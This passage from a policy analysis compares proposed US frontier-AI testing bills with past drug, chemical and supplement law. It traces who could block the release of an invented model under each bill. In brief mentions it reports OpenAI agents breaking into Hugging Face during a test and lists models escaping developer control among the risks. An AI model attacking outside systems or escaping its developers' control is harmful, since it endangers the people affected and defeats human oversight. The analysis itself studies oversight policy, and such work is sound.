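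The industry has defended the law for three decades. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, stresses that the law did not take away the FDA's power to approve supplements, because the FDA never had that power before 1994. It adds, correctly, that approval does not guarantee safety. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx and was slow to act on evidence that it caused heart attacks and strokes. The law's best-known champions in Congress were its sponsors, Republican Orrin Hatch of Utah, where many supplement companies are based, and Democrat Tom Harkin of Iowa.

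The law also remained in place after thousands of reports of harm from supplements containing ephedrine alkaloids, which people took to lose weight. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997 but did not ban the products until 2004, the first time it had removed a supplement from the market as an unreasonable risk. Congress later required companies to report serious injuries, but it did not require approval.

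GAO recommended in 2009 that the FDA seek more authority over supplements, and later asked Congress to consider granting it. The changes under discussion in 2026 are still about information. National Law Review's *Is Your Product Ready to Be Listed?* (2026) explains that a House bill would make companies list every product with the FDA in a public database. In October the FDA published final guidance on how to show that a new ingredient is safe, 32 years after the law first required it. Daniells (2026) reported in *NDI notifications* that parts of the guidance remain unfinished.

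### How these laws differ from an access-only mandate

The drug and chemical laws gave officials more power at the outset than an access-only mandate for AI would.

| Law | Company's duty before sale | If officials do nothing | Can officials stop the product first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906 | None | Sale is legal | No |
| Drugs, 1938 | Apply with evidence of safety | Sale becomes legal | Yes, by objecting |
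| Drugs, 1962 | Get approval | Sale stays illegal | Yes |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Give 90 days' notice | Manufacture becomes legal | Yes, if they can show a possible risk |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Get a finding on risk | Manufacture stays illegal | Yes |
| Supplements, 1994 | Give 75 days' notice of new ingredients | Sale becomes legal | They can object, but may have to prove their case in court |
| Access-only AI mandate | Give access or test results | Release is legal | No |

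Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market under the 1938 act, whereas a government tester with the same doubts about a model could only write to the developer. In 1962 and 2016 Congress changed what happened when officials did not respond. Turning an access-only mandate into licensing would be a bigger step, because Congress would have to create a new power to refuse release. The supplement law is the closest of the three to an access-only mandate, and it has changed the least.

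Supplement regulation may be a misleading guide to AI testing. The FDA oversees tens of thousands of products from companies it may never have heard of, while only a few developers make frontier models and none could launch one unnoticed. A government tester with access to the model would also learn more than EPA officials can from a chemical notice without test data.

### What moved the laws and what held them still

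Staff and records helped in both of the cases that ended in clearance. Kelsey could resist a drug company because the 1938 act had given FDA staff the job of reviewing applications. GAO used the EPA's records to tell Congress what share of notices lacked safety data. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are building similar experience with AI. They are also starting to define terms such as "universal jailbreak", much as the FDA defined "safety" and "efficacy" for drug companies.

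A disaster helps reform pass if someone already has a bill ready. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide cases each helped the FDA's allies argue for a reform they already wanted. No comparable reform was close to passing when the ephedrine deaths occurred, and they led to a ban on one group of ingredients. The chemical law changed without any single disaster, but the change took 40 years.

Some companies want a clear rule even if it is stricter. The main chemical industry association supported the 2016 reform, which also limited the states' power to restrict chemicals that the EPA had dealt with. After the June shutdown, Anthropic similarly called for a clear process for blocking unsafe models. Companies may later campaign to relax a rule they supported, as chemical companies are doing now.

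An organised industry is the most obvious force against requiring approval. Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, describes trade associations preparing for a new Congress within days of the election. Customers can be as important, since about three-quarters of Americans take a supplement at least occasionally and many would object if a familiar product disappeared. Even the FDA made concessions in the 1980s, when patients with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to experimental drugs. People who depend on an AI model for their work might also resist a law that delayed the next model.

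Defenders of a weak law can also argue that it already provides oversight. The Council for Responsible Nutrition cites the FDA's objections to about half of all notifications as evidence that the agency already checks new ingredients. That figure excludes companies that never notified the FDA. AI developers could likewise answer calls for licensing by saying that the government already tests their models. If the results were secret, outsiders could not tell how often developers had ignored a warning.

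Finally, companies may accept a federal testing duty in return for a ban on stricter state laws. The ban would do more than the duty itself to make weak rules permanent, because it would stop states from trying anything stronger. Some current AI bills in Congress raise this issue.

### The argument over AI

Belfield wants access first and licensing later. Developers would first have to notify the government before a large training run. The government could later require a risk assessment, and then its approval for the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. He expects the first institutions to create "internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Drug regulation developed roughly in this way, but the supplement law's biggest loophole, the missing list of old ingredients, has stayed open for 32 years. Belfield suggests an incentive that the FDA lacked, which is to let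 companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they follow the rules.

Others favor access because it avoids licensing. Jay Clayton is close to this position, since he wants the government informed but developers not held back. Whittlestone and Clark's argument for acting early and gently supports it more generally.

The EPA's delays are the best evidence for this side. An industry witness told the January hearing that 60% of the chemicals then under review had been waiting more than a year. A frontier model that waited a year for approval would be obsolete by the time it was released. An AI regulator with a dozen models to review might be much faster than an agency with hundreds of chemicals, but only if it had enough skilled staff.

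Hatheway's objection to review without consequence raises the opposite worry, that such a review could replace one with consequences. Companies facing the threat of stricter regulation might support a testing requirement they find tolerable because it makes licensing look unnecessary.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, identify two further obstacles to access growing into licensing. The first is that governments usually act after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. A catastrophe caused by an AI more capable than people might leave no chance to pass a better law. They also conclude that American agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could require approval. If so, CAISI could not turn its tests into a licensing system, however much it learned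 from them, unless Congress acted a second time.

Whether a supporter of licensing should back an access-only law depends on how much good access does by itself. Suppose licensing would prevent $10 billion of harm a year, testing access alone would prevent $2 billion, and Congress has a 30% chance of passing licensing if it does not pass an access law first. Holding out for licensing would then prevent an average of $3 billion of harm a year. An access law would prevent $2 billion for certain, and licensing would prevent another $8 billion if it passed later. The access law is the better choice as long as the chance of later licensing stays above 12.5%, which is less than half the original 30%.

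If access prevented only $500 million of harm, the chance of licensing would have to stay above about 26% for the access law to be worthwhile, so a small loss of political momentum would make the law a mistake. The calculation leaves out what licensing would cost developers and their customers, which is the main concern of those who hope that access will make licensing unnecessary.

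## Bills in Congress: where a testing duty becomes a veto

Congress would have to pass a law to turn government tests into licensing. Two senators proposed compulsory testing in September 2025, House members introduced two rival bills in July and November 2026, and Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. All four texts would require developers to give outside testers or assessors access to their most advanced models. They differ, often by only a few words, on who may then stop a release.

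Suppose that the developer of the invented model from the first section has $20 billion in annual revenue, makes the model available for testing on 1 March and plans to launch it on 1 April. On 20 March the testers discover that, without its refusal training, the model can break into the control software of water utilities, but the developer still wants to launch on time.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

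Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Section 4(a) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over whatever the programme needs on request, including code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying such a model unless they are "in compliance with subsection (a)". The fine for violating either subsection is at least $1 million a day.

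A developer would break the law by refusing the test, but the bill sets no pass mark and no waiting period. The department must send the developer a formal report on the risks it finds and develop "recommended" ways of containing them, and the developer may ignore both. Of the American bills, this one comes closest to requiring access alone, since even Senator Warner's requires delivery 21 days before release. The bill gives the department no power to approve or reject models, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as placing "pre-market approvals" in an energy agency.

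The developer of the hypothetical model could therefore read the department's report and launch on 1 April. It could also launch if the department had not finished testing, or had not started. The only doubt is over the word "participate", which the bill does not define. An energy secretary might argue that a developer that launches halfway through a test has not participated in it. If a court agreed, the department could delay a model's release for as long as it kept testing, because the bill sets no time limit. Congress could settle the question by adding a one-sentence definition of "participate".

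The bill's definitions would be poor criteria for deciding whether a model can be released. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots routinely do. The adverse incidents that testers must look for include a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which nobody can measure by testing a model before its release. Such broad categories do little harm in a law used only to collect data, but if Congress later made release depend on them, hardly any model would qualify.

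Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the American people better informed, and Blumenthal spoke of giving the public the information it needed. Congress would certainly learn more, but the public might not, because the programme's tests are classified and the bill doesn't require the results to be published.

The two senators also meant the programme to help Congress write the next law. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected to the bill partly for this reason. It argued that a duty to supply information, backed by fines, was already regulation in practice and was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". It also noted that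 the bill provided no new money. A weak notification rule for dietary supplements has lasted 32 years, which suggests that such a change is not certain, although no agency was sending Congress a licensing plan for supplement companies every year.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Biometric Update that testing before deployment is important but "not enough", and he wanted lawmakers to also require reports of harm after release. Under the bill, nobody would have to tell the department if a model attacked water utilities after release, even if testing had shown that it could.

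The fine is probably large enough to make most developers cooperate. The minimum is only a tenth of the revenue of a model that earns $10 million a day, but the bill sets no maximum, so a developer that refused could not know how much it would have to pay. Taking part costs much less, especially since a bad result carries no penalty.

### Recommendations that a developer must carry out

In June, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that the "purely voluntary nature" of President Trump's testing order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican.

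Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, developers would give the NSA each covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also supply information about each model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

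Warner's bill would also send similar models to the NSA but leave the developer free to ignore the agency's advice. Gottheimer's bill would make release depend on that advice, which moves the decision from the developer to the NSA. If the agency recommends that the developer of the invented model add a filter against attacks on industrial control systems, the developer can launch on 1 April only if the filter is ready. If the agency recommends waiting until the utilities have patched their software, the developer can no longer choose the launch date. That amounts to a release veto, though Gottheimer would probably dislike the term. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

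The veto expires if the agency does nothing. The review period for the hypothetical model ends on 31 March, or on 30 April if it is extended. Without an extension, the developer can launch on 1 April as planned. The American drug law of 1938 had the same default.

This default protects developers from the kind of delays that chemical companies face at the EPA, but it makes the law's effectiveness depend on the agency's staffing. Suppose five developers each release six new or substantially modified models a year, or 30 in all. If the NSA has two teams and each review takes 45 days, the agency can finish about 16. The other 14 could go on sale without a completed review. An agency that far behind might send every developer a vague recommendation on the last day, such as "strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", to keep its hold on the model. Congress could prevent this by requiring each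 recommendation to address a specific finding and by letting developers appeal.

The review also comes too late to prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, and a law requiring that models go to the NSA before release might not have covered them.

### Private assessors and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill relies on private assessors, called independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license and developers would hire. It does not require developers to give government testers access to a model.

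A developer must hire an assessor only if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The assessor may see the developer's unredacted records and systems and question its staff. It must report at least every six months, to the developer and the department at the same time. The assessor judges whether the developer's promises and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has kept its promises. The department can also order an extra assessment whenever it wants a finding checked.

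A model is safe enough under the act if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring the public $3 billion in benefits, and an attack on water utilities would cost $100 billion. If the assessor puts the chance of an attack at 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

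If the model fails, the assessor recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, or seven if the recommendations came in a supplemental report between the regular ones. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must send that opinion to the department. The act sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing the assessor access or failing to submit these documents. Refusing to make the corrections is not a listed violation, though the department's regulations might make some of them compulsory. Up to this point, the act requires access and disclosure but leaves the decision to release the model to the developer.

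Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who discovers such a risk must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. Because the power covers development, the Secretary can use it before a model is launched.

How often the Secretary could use the emergency power depends on the definition of "imminent", which ordinarily describes a harm that is about to happen. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to California's, covers any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. On a literal reading, the invented model presents an imminent catastrophic risk on the day it becomes available, even if nobody is planning an attack yet.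 A court might read "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning. Otherwise, the emergency power would apply to any model that could foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and would be close to a general veto over releases.

For the invented model, the assessor would have to alert the Secretary by 23 March. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if there was no time. A provisional order served on 25 March would take effect at once and could last until 9 May. A final order issued on 8 May, with written findings, could last until 6 August, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for doing so wilfully. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer could launch on 1 April.

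The developer can ask for a hearing at which the Commerce Department must justify the order, and the department must decide within 30 days. The courts cannot review a provisional order unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Under the FRONTIER Act, an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026 would end before a judge could hear an ordinary challenge to it. Unlike Anthropic, the developer would at least receive the reasons for the order, the conditions for lifting it, and a description of any possible repair.

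Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls again for that reason. They could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, and if they sent a letter without an explanation, the developer would have to prove the real reason.

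The same clause would limit a rival bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran planned to introduce a bill letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. If Congress passed both bills, the department could act against an imminent catastrophic risk only if the second law expressly referred to section 8.

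The case for private assessors is that the government has too few people who can test a frontier model, while licensed private assessors could attract them with better pay. The act would also give assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

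However, the developer chooses and pays the assessor. The act protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so one that carelessly missed a flaw could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages. Assessors may also lack the security clearances that Gottheimer considers essential, and without secret intelligence they may not know which utilities a hostile state has been studying.

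### A judge between the department and the model

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not stop a model by itself. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account of 16 October, reports that evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, which no other part of the government could do.

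Anthropic's draft has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but a shorter list of dangers. As reported, it covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that gave expert help with nerve gas would fall outside Anthropic's draft unless the final wording is broader than reported.

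The order of events matters more than the list, because the FRONTIER Act keeps the model off the market while the developer argues with the department, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it available until the department wins. Suppose the department asks the judge on 25 March to suspend the invented model, the developer releases it on 1 April, and the judge suspends it on 4 April. The model will have been on sale for three days. That may be tolerable if it runs on the developer's own computers, but if the developer published the weights on 1 April, the order would come too late. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency, which would remove most of this problem if the draft allows them.

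Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the same department shut down its two newest models in an evening. A judge is also less likely than a political appointee to favour a company or punish one. But judges don't know much about AI, and the department might have to rely on evidence it could not show in open court.

Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, CNA reported. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

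### The same launch under four texts

This table follows the invented finding of 20 March through each text.

| Text | Who learns of the finding, and when | Who can stop the launch | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer, with no deadline; Congress may learn from a yearly plan | Nobody, once the developer has taken part | It can launch on 1 April |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA at once; the developer when it receives the recommendations | The NSA | It can launch once the deadline passes, on 1 April or after 30 April |
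| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department by 23 March; the developer within a week; Congress within three days of any order | The Secretary of Commerce | It can launch on 1 April |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department within 72 hours of the completed assessment | A federal judge, if the department asks | It can launch on 1 April |

Under all four texts, the developer can eventually launch if officials stay silent, so none of them creates the kind of licensing that has applied to drugs since 1962. To prevent a launch, the NSA has to make a recommendation in time, the Secretary of Commerce has to find an imminent risk, and under Anthropic's draft the department has to persuade a judge. The Energy Department has no way to prevent a launch.

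Small amendments would change how much power these bills give the government to block a release. If section 4(b) of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also required a developer to have carried out the recommendations in its report, the Energy Department would gain a veto as strong as the NSA's, and possibly stronger, because the bill sets no deadline after which the developer could go ahead. Removing the deadline from the American AI Security Act would turn it into a licensing law. If the FRONTIER Act defined "imminent" by the harm instead of the risk, the Secretary could intervene only when an attack was close.

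The public would often be the last to learn of a problem. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment within 30 days, but not the supplemental reports that assessors write when they discover something new between assessments. The Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones. The developer of the invented model would have to publish a redacted summary of its own risk assessments by launch day. If the Secretary chose not to act, customers might not learn of the assessor's warning until the next regular report, up to six months later.

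### The fight over state laws

Obernolte and Trahan first published these ideas on 4 June 2026 in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and Trahan had already faced significant criticism for this provision, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made it "net-negative as written".

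The sponsors responded by turning the part about frontier models into a separate bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports seven weeks between the draft and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, which is fast for Congress.

The new bill would override fewer state laws, but permanently. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the sponsors evidently meant to override laws already in force, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

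States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, so a hospital could sue over a ransomware attack. Section 9 does not clearly forbid a plain ban on dangerous releases, such as the one New York dropped, though a court might read the auditing clause broadly enough to cover such a ban. A state could not require a certificate before release or compel a developer to give outside evaluators access to a model.

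The sponsors say one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The patchwork is still small. The three state laws share much of their text, and a developer that met the strictest deadline in each would comply with all of them. But other states may write quite different laws, and a company can't easily release one version of a model in Ohio and another in Texas.

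The federal law would also be stronger than the state laws in some respects. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety plans, while California lets developers decide how much to promise. Penalties of up to $1 million would accumulate daily. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could sue for those penalties and could also ask a court to order compliance, which California's law does not let its Attorney General do.

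The timing of the two parts is a serious weakness. Section 9 has no delayed start, so the state duties would apparently lapse when the act became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. The private assessments would start even later, about 18 months after enactment if everything happened on time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a developer would not need an assessor until a year after the department licensed one with room for a client. If an administration that disliked the law never licensed an assessor, the federal assessment duty would never begin, yet Illinois still could not enforce its audits. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement had started.

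The June draft included a section that would have protected whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper, but the FRONTIER Act has no such section. State protections for employees would probably remain in force, since they are not among the three subjects that section 9 covers.

Anthropic's draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as one.

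### Congress after the November 2026 elections

As far as the public record shows, neither chamber had voted on any of the four texts by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the American AI Security Act went to the same committee and the Intelligence Committee. Anthropic's draft had no known sponsor. Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce them.

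In September, ten representatives from both parties had tried to speed things up. They wrote to House leaders that voluntary reports and companies' own evaluations were not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Obernolte and Trahan both signed, but the measures ExecutiveGov lists from the letter do not include their own bill. The main measure listed would require developers to report on their training data and algorithms.

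The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll which found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on how more than half of voters chose. The new majority has not settled who would write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

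Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could then set stricter rules than Congress. That would answer Bullock's main objection to the June draft, but it would give up the single national standard that Obernolte wants. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and it would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models.

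Other proposals are closer to a veto. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk. A Senate bill from December 2024 would have set up a federal office to evaluate models and prohibited the deployment of risky ones, which goes further than any of the four texts. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Gottheimer said in November that Congress could not do everything on "day one", and suggested starting with national security and critical infrastructure.

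Any of these bills would still need Republican support. Under the Senate's usual rules, ending debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump has promised not to hold AI back and could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

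States face fewer obstacles. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Lau and colleagues think states may act before Congress does. Each new state law on frontier models would give developers another reason to want a federal law, and state officials would have more to lose if Congress overrode state laws.
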